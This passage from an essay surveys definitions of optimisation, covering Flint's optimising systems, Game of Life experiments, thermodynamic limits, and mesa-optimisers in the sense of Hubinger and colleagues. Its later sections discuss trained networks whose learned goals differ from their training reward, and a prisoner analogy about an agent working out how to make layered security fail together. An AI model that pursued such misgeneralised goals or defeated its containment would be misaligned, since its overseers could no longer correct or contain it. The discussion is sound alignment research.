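|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004, 1.008, … | √2 |
| 10 | 6.08, 5.23, 4.70, … | √2 |
| −10 | −6.08, −5.23, −4.70, … | −√2 |
| 0 | none | stops at 0 |
| 16 | −0.256, −0.258, … | −√2 |
| 21.5 | −18.1, 5.42, 4.83, … | √2 |
| 23 | −25.5, 40.5, −225, … | grows without limit |

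The factor 1.008 − 0.004x² explains these results. When x is between √2 and about 15.9 (the square root of 252), the factor is between 0 and 1, so the estimate shrinks but stays positive. When x is between 0 and √2, the factor is slightly more than 1, so the estimate grows. In both cases the next estimate is below 6.2, and from there the program approaches √2 without overshooting. By symmetry, starting points between about −15.9 and 0 lead to −√2. At 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops at once, even though f has a local maximum there.

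Beyond 15.9, the factor is negative and the estimate changes sign. Up to about 22.4 (the square root of 502), the estimate still gets smaller in size, so the program eventually settles, but the number of sign changes determines whether it settles at √2 or −√2. Beyond 22.4, each estimate is larger in size than the last, until the computer can no longer store it.

The basin's edges depend on the target set. If the target set contains only √2, overwriting the estimate with −3 takes the program out of its basin. If it also contains −√2, the same change is harmless, and the basin includes almost every number below 22.4 in absolute value. Flint says that a system "dies" when something pushes it past the edge of its basin, as would happen to this program if its estimate jumped to 23. A smaller step size moves the edge outwards. With a step size of 0.0001, the edge is at about 70.7, but the program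 needs about ten times as many steps.

Flint also says that a disturbed run, given time to converge fully, gives exactly the same digits as an undisturbed one. This isn't quite true with his stopping rule, because a run that approaches √2 from below stops just under it, and one that approaches from above stops just over it, about a billionth away. When a reader asked about the last digit, Flint accepted that he had overstated the stability of such programs.

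### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint compares optimising systems partly by their robustness, meaning how many features of a system one can disturb, and how severely, before it stops tending towards its target. The square-root program recovers from changes to its estimate but not from every change to its step size. Changing the step size from 0.001 to 1 prevents the program from settling at √2, because near that point each step makes the error about fifteen times larger. A self-driving car may cope with being moved to another part of the road, but not with having critical parts of its code scrambled.

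Duality is how far one can separate the part that does the optimising from the part it works on. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. The robot can deal with many changes to the vase and the room, but many tiny changes to the robot itself would stop it working. This suggests that one could find the optimiser by looking for the part that tolerates the least damage. One reader liked the idea but objected that a well-built AI should survive the loss of a server or a corrupted hard drive, yet would still be the part that does the optimising. Flint agreed that duality is not a good test for the presence of an AI.

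Retargetability is how easily a tiny change can give a system a different target without making it worse at reaching its target. If we replace the 2 with a 3 in the formula for the slope, the square-root program finds √3 just as reliably. A robot's goal is stored in a few memory cells, so changing those can make it move the vase somewhere else. A microscopic change generally won't make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. Flint puts the tree in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would require the same genetic edit in all of its cells. Turning a thermostat's dial or making its sensor read too low changes the temperature the system reaches, but tampering with the heater is more likely to stop it from reaching any chosen temperature.

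The two programs for the counter game play identically but differ in retargetability. With piles of up to 12,000 counters, switching to the version in which whoever takes the last counter loses would require about 9,000 new digits in the table, but still only one reversed line in the searching program. So although Flint's basic definition doesn't mention internal structure, retargetability depends on it.

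### Billiard balls, trees, bottle caps and livers

Flint's example of a system that doesn't optimise is a billiard table with the balls in motion. If someone moves one ball a few inches, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so he concludes that the system has no target set to return to. I don't think his own definition supports this conclusion. When he discusses the ball in the valley, he counts its velocity as part of its configuration. If we do the same here, the table tends towards the tiny set of configurations in which nothing moves, however we disturb the balls.

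A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted under the essay, identified full pockets as another target for the table. Without friction or energy loss, the balls would keep bouncing until nearly all had fallen into pockets, where they would stay. The table therefore optimises for full pockets if friction counts as an outside disturbance, but not if it is part of the system. She made a similar point about a satellite, which Flint excludes because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. Atmospheric drag slowly brings the satellite down, so it tends towards ending up as scorched metal on the Earth's surface.

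The tree fits Flint's definition much better. He imagines a sealed cube, 100 metres on each side, containing soil, air and one tree. The target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached its maximum size. There are very many of these, since the branches can divide in different ways, but they are a tiny share of all arrangements of the same atoms, most of which are a uniform gas. The basin contains every arrangement with a living tree, including a seed in the ground. If someone cuts off a branch or moves some soil, the tree may end up with a different shape, but it still grows to full size.

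No part of the cube stands out as the optimiser. Natural selection explains why such trees exist, but it doesn't make this one grow. DNA seems a better candidate, but each cell has its own copy, and damage to a few barely affects the tree. DNA also needs the cell's machinery to make proteins, and the rest of the tree to gather water and energy.

Filan had used a bottle cap against definitions based on improbable outcomes. Flint argues that a capped bottle of water is not an optimising system, because if someone moves a single molecule outside, the cap doesn't return it. The water ends up inside only if it is already there, so the basin is no larger than the target set. The Johns Hopkins researcher thought this argument relied on an arbitrary choice of basin. She imagined a special cap that lets molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, all the water would eventually collect in the bottle,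 so the special cap would belong to an optimising system. She proposed starting with a basin that includes water outside the bottle, then checking whether the water ends up inside. The ordinary cap fails this test too, so her objection improves the method without changing Flint's conclusion.

Flint agrees that a person who works for money forms an optimising system together with the economy, because the person can overcome many obstacles to a high bank balance. The person's liver is necessary for this, but he denies that there is generally an answer to which component does the optimising. He compares this question to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true source of its motion. He would ask only whether the whole is an optimising system.

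Filan replied that he regards the liver as an optimiser, because it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable. He had only denied that it optimises his income. Flint's notion of disturbance can express this distinction, although Flint doesn't use it this way. If a thief empties the bank account, the person works to refill it, while the liver carries on as before. But the liver does adjust its activity when a meal changes the composition of the blood, and this helps restore the earlier composition.

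Dovetail's *Optimizer* still tries to identify which part of a system is responsible for the optimisation. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and only one of them leads to optimisation, it takes this as good evidence that the region is an optimiser. This test works for the robot and the vase, since the vase stays where it is if we replace the robot with a rock. But the person stops earning if we remove their liver, so the test also suggests that the liver is an optimiser, which was Filan's original problem. The page acknowledges that the test may not be sufficient, and that a region may stop being an optimiser when its surroundings change.

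### Judging a policy together with its environment

Flint's approach makes it impossible to judge a policy on its own. He doesn't count a face-recognition network as an optimising system if it only passes each image once through a fixed series of layers. A chess network might compute its moves the same way, and by itself it has no set of configurations to which it returns. But the system made up of the network, a board and an opponent may tend towards checkmate for the same side from many positions, even if somebody disturbs the game by moving a piece.

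The counter game shows how much the environment matters. Both programs follow the same policy, and the target is winning. Against a perfect opponent, the policy loses only from piles of four, eight and twelve, but even from the nine winning piles, a single disturbance can make it lose. If the policy leaves four counters and somebody removes one, the opponent takes the other three and wins.

Against an opponent who chooses legal moves at random, the same policy always wins from those nine piles. From a pile of four it takes one, and the opponent then has a one in three chance of taking the remaining three, so the policy wins with probability 2/3. From eight it wins with probability 8/9, and from twelve with probability 26/27. The policy now wins more often than not from all twelve piles.

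The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested a way to attribute some of this success to a component. In his proposal, an object solves a task if adding it to the task's environment turns the whole into an optimising system for the task's target set. The object performs better if the system reaches the target faster and withstands more disturbance, and it is more general if it solves more kinds of task. He noticed that an accounting program would meet this definition, because together with a human it forms an optimising system for correct accounts. To exclude it, he suggested also requiring the system to withstand changes in what the human does.

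Under this proposal, we could test a language-model agent such as Claude Code by deleting a file partway through its task and checking whether it still produces a working program. The test wouldn't identify the agent's motives. Shah counted this as a drawback, because the framework doesn't account for what a system is trying to do.

We could test a chain of reasoning in a similar way, treating the text so far as its configuration and the replacement of one step with a wrong one as the disturbance. The reasoning forms an optimising system for the right answer if the model usually corrects the mistake and still reaches that answer, but not if the mistake carries through to the end. Scoring only the final answer wouldn't reveal this difference, because robust and fragile reasoning can reach the same answer when no step is replaced.

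### Optimising in one step

Some cognitive processes don't approach their result gradually, so there is no gradual approach to disturb. Wentworth's main objection to Flint's definition was that it requires time, since a system has to move from outside the target set to inside it. The mathematical problem of maximising a function doesn't involve time. He described a program that finds the minimum of a convex function (one shaped like a single bowl) by working out a formula for the slope and solving for the point where the slope is zero.

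For f(x) = x² − 6x + 10, such a program finds the slope 2x − 6 and returns 3, without making a series of estimates that get closer to 3. If somebody changes the 6 in the slope to an 8 before the last step, the program returns 4, and nothing corrects the mistake. Yet when nobody interferes, it solves an optimisation problem exactly. Wentworth also mentioned a system that tests many options in parallel and picks the best.

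One reader proposed reserving "maximiser" for anything that finds the best value and "optimiser" for anything that improves step by step. Another replied that a solver of Wentworth's kind relies entirely on an internal model of the problem rather than on repeated attempts. Adam Shimi later wrote about "atomic" optimisation, borrowing the term from distributed computing, where other processes can never observe an atomic operation partway through. If an optimisation is atomic, nothing outside can disturb it midway, so only its starting point can vary.

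However, varying the starting configuration doesn't make Flint's definition work for one-step solvers. Wentworth's program overwrites the answer's memory cell with 3 whatever the cell contains at first, so in that sense many configurations lead to one. The same is true of a program that always writes 0 into the cell, which doesn't solve anything. Flint's definition seems to describe optimisation through feedback well, but one-step solvers need a definition that refers to the problem they solve.

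Wentworth added that many programs iterate on only part of a problem. Some methods for analysing matrices, for example, divide the problem into smaller ones and solve each by repeated improvement, but combine the results without iterating. He suspects that much reasoning works like this. If so, we might find a robust target in each small process without learning what the whole process is for.

### Attractors and the size of the target set

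In a review published with *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the definition isn't especially new. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how states change over time, already has the concept of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system evolves from a range of starting points, called its basin. Kosoy also wrote that the phrase "despite perturbations" is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside the basin, the system still reaches the target, because it does so from every point in the basin.

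Flint acknowledged the connection, though he said he didn't know whether the theory covers systems that converge in some dimensions but not others. Kosoy answered that this is standard. Flint also gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that is itself an attractor, which contradicts his earlier reason for excluding satellites. Kosoy seems right about the mathematics, at least for a single disturbance. Repeated disturbances can keep a system from ever reaching its target. If somebody resets the square-root estimate to 10 after every few steps, it stays in the basin but never reaches √2. The definition's value therefore depends on how well it sorts real systems. Kosoy's main complaint is that it leaves out learning, which Kosoy thinks separates agents from other optimising systems.

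Flint gives no rule for how small the target set must be. One reader considered a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. If we measure optimisation by comparing the size of the target set with the size of the basin, the program scores 8 bits with an 8-bit variable, because 256 configurations lead to one. With a 64-bit variable it scores 64 bits, although the task is no harder. Adding irrelevant variables that the system resets also enlarges the basin. The reader thought a preference for simple descriptions might help, but the result would still, in their view, depend on the observer's assumptions.

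Requiring the basin to be larger than the target set can also exclude too much. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI that only wants to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and stops caring once something disturbs the pieces. The AI may defend the position skilfully, but it never restores it, so the basin is no larger than the target set.

Some goals have no target set. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, gave the example of travelling as fast as possible, since at any speed one would still try to go faster. He proposed defining optimisation as a tendency to increase a utility function instead. Flint worried that this would count everything as an optimising system, because some preference ordering fits any course of events. Ngo replied that if somebody moves a rock out of a box, nothing happens afterwards, so only a constant utility function would make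 the rock an optimising system. This persuaded Flint that an ordering might work if one also measured how tightly it constrains the system.

Ergodic systems cause a different problem. From almost any start, an ergodic system spends time in every region of its state space in proportion to the region's size. If ten gas molecules move independently in a box, all ten are in the left half about 1/1,024 of the time. Almost every start eventually leads to that small set of states, so if a definition only required a system to reach its target, the gas would count as optimising for an empty right half. But the molecules soon spread out again, so the definition must also require a system to stay in the target set, or return to it much more reliably than it would by chance.

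### Optimising systems in the Game of Life

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) makes some of these notions precise in a very simple world. Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step. These rules don't mark a boundary between an agent and its environment, because both are patterns of live cells.

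Let p be a pattern, c its surroundings, and c(p) the board that results from placing p in c. A property P is a set of boards. The pattern p is robust for P within a set C of surroundings if, for every c in C, the run that starts from c(p) reaches a board in P. The basin of attraction is the largest such C. A disturbance can come from within the game. For example, the surroundings may contain a glider, a group of five live cells that travels diagonally, on course to hit the pattern later.

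An eater is a pattern that destroys gliders arriving from a suitable direction and then recovers its shape. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to a ball in a valley, because many boards with an eater and approaching gliders end up with only the eater. They compare a glider to a satellite, because a collision can redirect it and it doesn't resume its old path. A block, a square of four live cells that never changes by itself, corresponds to the bottle cap. Of the three, they count only the eater as an optimising system.

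Those verdicts are less clear than they look. A follow-up note points out that any finite pattern withstands stray cells that die before they affect it, so every finite pattern would count as an optimising system. The block can also recover from damage. If one of its cells dies, the gap has exactly three live neighbours, so the cell comes back to life at the next step. But a single extra cell beside the block can destroy it. The block's basin is therefore larger than its target set, but very small.

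One reader suggested dealing with the stray cells by separating systems that don't affect each other. If two planets twenty light years away are about to collide, the universe tends towards that collision whatever people on Earth do, but the people have nothing to do with it. Likewise, a distant cell that dies by itself shouldn't count towards the robustness of a block.

The study also defines retargetability. A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal. Rotating a glider gun, which fires a stream of gliders, can send the gliders into any quarter of the board. A pattern that implements a Turing machine, a simple general-purpose computer, can produce many different outputs depending on its input tape. But if a small change to the tape is enough to change the goal, an accident in the surroundings can change it too.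 Krakovna and Kumar therefore suspect a trade-off between retargetability and robustness, though they leave its extent open. They also leave "small" undefined, having considered counting boards or live cells, and using the length of the shortest program that produces a pattern, but found no clearly correct choice.

### Paying for lower entropy

A tree in a sealed chamber eventually runs out of energy and decays, and the chamber's contents become a uniform gas. Flint doesn't regard this as a serious challenge to his definition. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring only that the system tend towards its target until some time T. He also considers whether the universe is an optimising system, since it tends towards maximum entropy. He calls it an extremely weak one at best, because almost every possible configuration is already close to maximum entropy, which makes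 the target set nearly as large as the basin.

Reversibility raises a more basic difficulty. In December 2025, Daniel C, who works with Aram Ebtekar on the thermodynamics of computation, noted that the underlying laws of physics never turn two different complete states of a closed system into the same state. So if we describe every particle, a large basin can't shrink into a small target set. Whether the square-root program starts from 1 or 10, the memory cell for the estimate ends up at √2, so something else, such as the pattern of heat in the room, must differ between the two runs. Convergence is possible only in part of the system, or in a description that leaves out some detail.

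Daniel C describes three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of one part of the world without reducing the total. If a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, an agent that makes sure it shows heads reduces the coin's entropy from one bit to zero. The agent can do this by releasing at least one bit of entropy into the environment as waste heat. It can also look at the coin, turn it over if necessary, and keep a record of what it saw, which moves the bit from the coin into the agent's memory. Finally, if the agent's memory already matches the coin, the agent can use that knowledge to set the coin to heads without increasing the entropy of anything else.

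The last possibility may look like a free gain, but a formula shows why the total stays the same. If H is entropy and I(A; S) is the mutual information between the agent A and the subsystem S, meaning how much each reveals about the other, then

H(A, S) = H(A) + H(S) − I(A; S)

At first the agent's memory and the coin each have one bit of entropy. They also share one bit of mutual information, which is the agent's knowledge of the coin, so the total entropy is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. By the end, the agent has used up that knowledge to reduce the coin's entropy to zero. The coin and the memory now share no information, so the total is still 1 + 0 − 0 = 1.

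In the thought experiment known as Maxwell's demon, a demon watches gas molecules in a divided box and opens a small door only for those moving from left to right, until all the gas is on one side. The gas then has less entropy, but the demon's memory fills up because it must retain where each molecule began. Similarly, the one-way bottle cap would need a memory or a way to release entropy to collect the water as described.

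In this account, an agent's capacity to optimise depends partly on how much free memory it has. Ordinary entropy depends on a probability distribution, but an observer's beliefs shouldn't change what a demon can do, so Daniel C prefers algorithmic entropy. In the simplest case, this is the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state. A row of a thousand coins that alternate between heads and tails has low algorithmic entropy, because a very short program prints the pattern. A demon could record that row in little memory, whereas a row without any pattern would need about 1,000 bits. The measure depends on the choice of programming language, though Ebtekar and Marcus Hutter have argued that this makes little difference for realistic computers.

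## Optimisation as a search carried out inside the system

Flint's definition applies to a tree or a thermostat even if nobody knows how it works inside. Hubinger and colleagues instead define an optimiser by what happens inside it. The system must search through a space of options for those that score high on an objective function, and it must contain an explicit representation of that function. They had trained networks in mind, but the definition applies to anything that runs an algorithm.

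The options may be outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies. An algorithm that trains a neural network searches through possible values of the weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. A planning algorithm searches through plans. In the counter game, the searching program's options are the legal moves.

Search is harder to identify, because the paper doesn't specify how many options a system must compare, or how. Many game-playing networks score every available action and take the one with the highest score, which is a comparison of options if we read the definition literally. Hubinger and colleagues evidently require more. They write that if anyone could train an ordinary network of this kind to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, and would then be an optimiser, which implies that it isn't one already. Their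 example of a network that does search is TreeQN, which predicts the states that would follow from different sequences of actions and uses this tree of predictions to calculate its scores. TreeQN's designers built the search in, but the paper cites experiments in which recurrent networks, which can carry information from one step to the next, learned optimisation algorithms by themselves.

The searching program represents its objective in the line that determines who has won when the pile is empty. Real thermostats also represent their objective explicitly, as Demski points out in *Selection vs Control*, since they store a target temperature. But a thermostat isn't an optimiser by this definition, because it doesn't search. The bottle cap, the ball, the liver and the tree aren't optimisers either. Stockfish clearly is one, but a lookup table can't be, however well it plays. Whether Claude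 Code is an optimiser depends on what its network computes.

### Base optimisers and mesa-optimisers

When training produces a network that searches, there are two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the trained network the mesa-optimiser. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". A mesa-optimiser is one level below the training algorithm, while a meta-optimiser is one level above it and might, for example, tune its settings.

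Each optimiser has its own objective. Suppose we train a network to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red, and reward it with 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. That reward is the base objective. If the trained network compares possible routes, the criterion by which it compares them is its mesa-objective. This might be to reach a door or to reach something red, because both criteria favour the same routes in every training maze. They favour different routes in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. After training, the reward no longer influences what the network does, so a network with the second criterion would still navigate skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

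The paper also defines a system's behavioural objective as the one its behaviour appears to optimise. More precisely, it is the objective that inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring objectives from behaviour, would recover if it worked perfectly. A bottle cap has a trivial behavioural objective, but a mesa-optimiser is more likely to have an informative one because it chooses its outputs according to its mesa-objective.

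Evolution is the paper's main analogy. Plants only carry out responses that evolution has already selected, but human brains also run searches of their own, for objectives that differ from evolution's. For instance, people who decide not to have children do badly by evolution's standard. *Optimisation* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, makes a similar distinction. When something is very good at achieving an outcome, predictions about how to achieve it may guide the behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it achieves the outcome. The essay adds that the two often occur together, as they would in a mesa-optimiser.

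### Selection and control

Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* in response to the paper. He thinks people use "optimiser" for two kinds of thing, and that Hubinger and colleagues define only one.

His example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate solution, evaluates it, and then tries another, usually a small variation. It sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck, but does so less often as it goes on. It can try any candidate, trying one doesn't affect the quality of the others, and only the final answer matters. A filter that accepts some things and rejects others is also a selection process, but a weak one, because it makes only one pass.

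His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which senses where the heat is and adjusts its course. It flies only once, and every adjustment affects where it can go next. *Control vs Selection* (2024) contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its owner to any point in space and back. The owner could find the target by visiting one place after another, and visiting the wrong place would do no harm.

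The thermostat is also a controller. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, with many sensors and ways to respond, but no single place where the target is stored. A guided missile may be even more sophisticated, tracking its target in a simple model of the world and calculating its course from a formula. Demski isn't sure how real missiles work, but a missile like this would have a model and an explicit objective, and would still not meet the paper's definition because it never compares courses.

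A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game well and can't take back a move, but it chooses its moves by selection, evaluating very many of them without playing them. Demski thinks using selection like this is the best way we know to build a very powerful controller. He also thinks systems begin to resemble agents before they use selection, so he doesn't want to restrict "optimisation" to selection.

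Search and control can be nested further. A good search algorithm has to decide which candidate to evaluate next, and this is a control problem because each evaluation uses computing time that can't be recovered. Some algorithms build a model of how good the untested candidates are likely to be, and could search within that model for the best candidate to test next.

### Three ways to draw the line

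Demski has no formal definition of the distinction, and tries out several criteria.

The quality of feedback does not reliably separate selection from control, although it does distinguish some cases. Simulated annealing can get a perfect evaluation of any candidate, while a missile learns the full result of its choices only when it is too late to change them. If candidates became harder and harder to evaluate, a search would eventually have to produce a single answer without testing anything, as a controller does. But stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, estimates how good a set of weights is from small samples of data, and chess programs rely on rough evaluations of positions because they can't follow every line to the end of the game. Demski counts both as selection. Conversely, a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

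Demski then considers a criterion based on whether earlier choices affect later ones. In chess, a move changes which moves are available afterwards, but a search can consider its candidates in any order without changing them. The difficult case is the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. Playing a machine doesn't change any machine's average payout, so by this criterion the gambler is selecting. Demski disagrees, because the gambler wins or loses money on every play and has to weigh learning about the machines against using the best one found so far.

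This suggests a third criterion, whether only the final result matters (offline) or every result along the way does (online). Bad answers early in a network's training don't matter offline, but they would if a company trained it from scratch on a live website, where each one reaches a customer. This criterion classifies the bandit as a control problem, as Demski wants. He calls it the best definition so far but rejects it because evolution, which he regards as obviously a selection process, seems to run online.

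Two readers doubted that evolution is a good example of selection. One checked evolution against Demski's list of features and found only one of them, direct feedback on each candidate. Evolution can only modify existing organisms, the quality of an organism depends on what evolved before it, and there is no final output. If these readers are right, evolution isn't a counterexample, and the third criterion is more defensible than Demski thought.

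He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. We can analyse a chess program from the inside, by asking how it compares moves, or from the outside, by asking how often it wins. Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, agreed and thought the mesa-objective roughly corresponds to the inside view and the behavioural objective to the outside view.

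This also affects how the paper's definition relates to Flint's. A reader of Demski's post suggested that every internal search is an optimising system in Flint's sense, but not vice versa. Another reader objected that a search based on a false model of the world may optimise nothing outside itself. They settled this by considering where to draw the system's boundary. A search that improves its answer step by step drives the computer's memory towards a good answer, even if acting on it would achieve nothing.

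### Whether search is only a substitute for a solution

Demski described control as what remains when testing candidates takes too many resources. A commenter with a background in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, thought Demski had this backwards and that people search only when they haven't solved the control problem.

Suppose a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 102°F. The fastest way to heat it is to leave the heater on until the water is warm enough, so there is no need to search through patterns of switching it on and off. A search may be unnecessary even if the sensors are noisy. If we know how noisy they are, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, calculates the best estimate directly. The commenter compared searching to approximating the area under a curve by adding up thousands of thin strips, and direct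 calculation to solving the integral for the exact area.

The counter game has a solution of this sort, which makes search unnecessary. A third program could divide the number of counters by four and remove as many as the remainder, or one if there is no remainder. From a pile of six, it would take two. It would make the same moves as the other two programs without comparing moves or storing a table, so by the paper's definition it isn't an optimiser.

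Demski agreed with most of this, but not with the idea that search is for situations we know little about. Search works best in games like chess, where the rules are completely known and nothing is hidden or random. A player who knows the rules perfectly still needs to search, because nobody has found a formula that gives the best move directly from the rules.

### Why the authors require search

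Hubinger explained the choice of definition to Filan in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He thought it very hard to answer the paper's question of how likely training is to produce an optimiser without saying what an optimiser looks like inside. Filan objected that training mostly selects for behaviour, so it might be easier to predict what a network will do than how it will do it. Hubinger accepted that training works this way, but replied that we can't tell from behaviour in training whether a network searches or follows a collection of rules of thumb, and that the two may behave very differently elsewhere. If several networks do equally well in training, which one we get depends on the training algorithm's inductive biases, such as a preference for simple networks. Those biases favour some internal structures over others, so we can't use them to predict whether training will produce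 an optimiser if we define optimisers only by their behaviour.

Search also has a possible advantage in varied environments, which the paper illustrates with a small model. Suppose an environment comes in N versions, each of which needs a completely different policy. The training algorithm can supply P bits of optimisation. It can use them to tune the network's responses, but then it has to divide them among all N versions. It can also use f(x) of its bits to produce a network that performs x bits of optimisation for itself, in whichever version it meets. The optimisation available in each version is then

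(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the model assumes that training chooses the x that makes this as large as possible. The paper leaves f unspecified. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the results are:

| Versions (N) | Bits per version from tuning alone | Bits per version with the best x | Part of these from the network's own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,002.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 125 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

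Search adds almost nothing with ten versions of the task, but with a thousand it is best to devote the whole budget to it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. An especially important one here is that different versions of a task compete for the training algorithm's effort. They needn't, as in the counter game, where the best move depends on the pile but a single rule covers every pile.

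They also argue that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. The list of turns that solves one long maze may be longer than a program that solves any maze, so a training algorithm that strongly favours short programs might produce a general maze-solver even if it trains on only one maze. Favouring fast programs would have the opposite effect, because following a stored route is quicker than searching for one. Some tasks don't need search. For example, simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly.

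Mikulik gave a further reason in the discussion under *Selection vs Control*. A selector works by choosing whatever scores well on its objective, so it will still do that when given an input very unlike any it has met before. A controller seems more likely to stop working. A selector that has learned the wrong objective could therefore keep pursuing it competently in new situations, which is the danger the paper is about.

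He had "fairly low confidence" in this argument, and thought a system might well behave coherently across a very broad range of inputs without any selection. The program that uses remainders does this, playing perfectly however many counters there are. So search isn't necessary for coherent behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, at least in a game this simple. Search doesn't guarantee it either, because the system's model of the world may be wrong in a new situation. The paper assumes that search is enough to make coherent objectives likely, but says in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

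Demski was particularly interested in controllers like his missile, which have an explicit model and objective but don't search. He suspected that training could produce simple ones, and pointed out that limiting computing time to prevent mesa-optimisers might not prevent these controllers, because they don't spend time searching. Mikulik doubted that such controllers could handle harder tasks. He would be somewhat surprised if a rocket could choose a good target for itself and evade countermeasures well without search. Neither had evidence from trained networks.

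Mikulik would have preferred a definition based only on behaviour, since behaviour is what causes harm, but he and his co-authors hadn't found one that worked. He said the vagueness of all these concepts was his main reason for doubting whether concerns about mesa-optimisers were legitimate.

### Whether humans qualify

*Risks from Learned Optimization* treats human brains as mesa-optimisers. Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that they clearly don't meet its definition. People usually consider at most three or four alternatives before they act, so what they do depends mostly on the rules of thumb that suggest those alternatives. He also saw little reason to think that the brain compares them against an explicit objective function.

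Barnett also gave the example of a simple network that moves around a grid containing chests and keys. It gets rewards for opening chests, which requires keys. It could do well in training by following the wall until a key comes into view and then moving towards the key. From outside, the network might appear to search for plans that yield more keys, but it would only be following a rule. If it kept collecting keys after it had more than enough, it would be competently pursuing the wrong thing without being a mesa-optimiser. He therefore preferred to talk about "malign generalisation", in which a system behaves so badly in new situations that we would rather it had failed completely.

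One reader answered that the people who planned the September 11 attacks must have searched through possible plans for those that served their aims. Barnett replied that he meant typical human actions, such as walking around, looking for food and talking to people. He accepted that a terrorist organisation's deliberations might qualify.

Another reader asked whether such occasional searches might be all that matters, and imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol never plans to escape, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour gathering information and working out how to escape. Bob's psychology is much closer to Carol's, but a prison architect has to treat him like Alice. If the prison has five layers of security and each works 90 per cent of the time, Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail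 at once, a probability of 1 in 100,000. Bob will try to make them all fail together. This seems a good answer to Barnett if the purpose of the definition is to identify danger. But it supports a weaker claim than the paper's, because although Bob sometimes searches for a way out, most of what he does isn't the result of that search.

Hubinger took a similar view in an exchange with Mikulik, which appears in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. He still used "mesa-optimiser" for something that mechanistically implements search, and thought humans probably count but are "fairly non-central". He probably wouldn't count a collection of rules of thumb unless the rules guided a planning process.

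### What makes an objective explicit

The paper doesn't define "explicitly represented". Barnett took it to mean that the information is easy to extract, and predicted that extracting any consistent objective from a human brain would be very difficult. A reader asked why an objective must be written in symbols. If the brain stores one in the connections between its neurons and uses it to compare options, that might be explicit enough.

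Under Barnett's interpretation, whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on our tools for reading its objective. If nobody can read a network's objective today but somebody finds a way next year, the network would become an optimiser without changing at all. That hardly fits a definition that is supposed to depend only on the system's internal structure. A more stable condition would require the system to have a part that scores the options, where changing that part changes which option the search picks. This might include the reader's brain connections, but it is also harder to check.

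The condition matters in practice because, if a trained network contains an explicit objective, researchers could try to find, read and correct it. Barnett warned that this approach may fail if networks contain no such objective.

Mikulik was willing to give up the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but not the claim that a trained system's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. Rohin Shah distinguished three levels of worry. A system might generalise badly in some arbitrary way, it might generalise badly in a way that makes it reasonable to attribute the wrong goal to it, or it might contain an explicit search with an explicit world model and utility function. He thought the paper led most readers to worry about explicit search, and wanted them to worry about wrong goals in general. Mikulik agreed,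 and admitted that he usually meant Shah's middle level when he said "mesa-optimiser", although that wasn't strictly what the term meant. Others still thought search was important. One suspected that all the most worrying models would search at least as much as humans do, and hoped this would let researchers separate a model into parts they could examine.

### Containing an optimiser and being one

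Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimiser" to refer to the whole trained network, not to a subsystem or subagent within it. An early reader thought this conflicted with their suggestion that a network which learns to predict people may have to reason about how people optimise, and could then use the same machinery to optimise for itself. The reader argued that the policy would then control when the machinery ran and for what purpose, so it would contain an optimiser without being one. One answer was that training would have produced all of this, and that a system can use its internal machinery in any way. The reader had already understood that, and it doesn't remove the distinction between containing an optimiser and being one.

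Suppose a network predicts a chess player's next move by searching for the player's best move. The search's explicit objective is for the player to win, but the network's task is to predict the move correctly. The search may help it do that just as well when the player goes on to lose. Anyone who found the search and assumed its objective was also the network's would be wrong.

The same distinction matters when correcting a system by changing the objective of its search. One system might consist of a single search. It uses a model of the world to look for a sequence of actions that would achieve its goal, then carries out the first action. Replacing the goal would change everything this system does. Another system might choose its own subgoals, turn each into a search problem, and pass it to a standard search algorithm. Replacing the objective of one of these searches would change how the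 system pursues one subgoal, but the part that chooses the subgoals would stay the same.

If somebody asks a language model for the cheapest of three flights, it may write down the three prices, compare them and choose the lowest. That chain of reasoning meets all three conditions in the paper's definition, and anyone can read its objective. If the next person wants the fastest flight, the same model will compare durations instead. The cognitive process is an optimiser in each case, but neither objective belongs to the policy, which only contains such processes and runs them on request. Whether the policy has a more lasting objective that determines how it responds to requests is a separate question.

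### Optimisers as systems that are easy to rewrite

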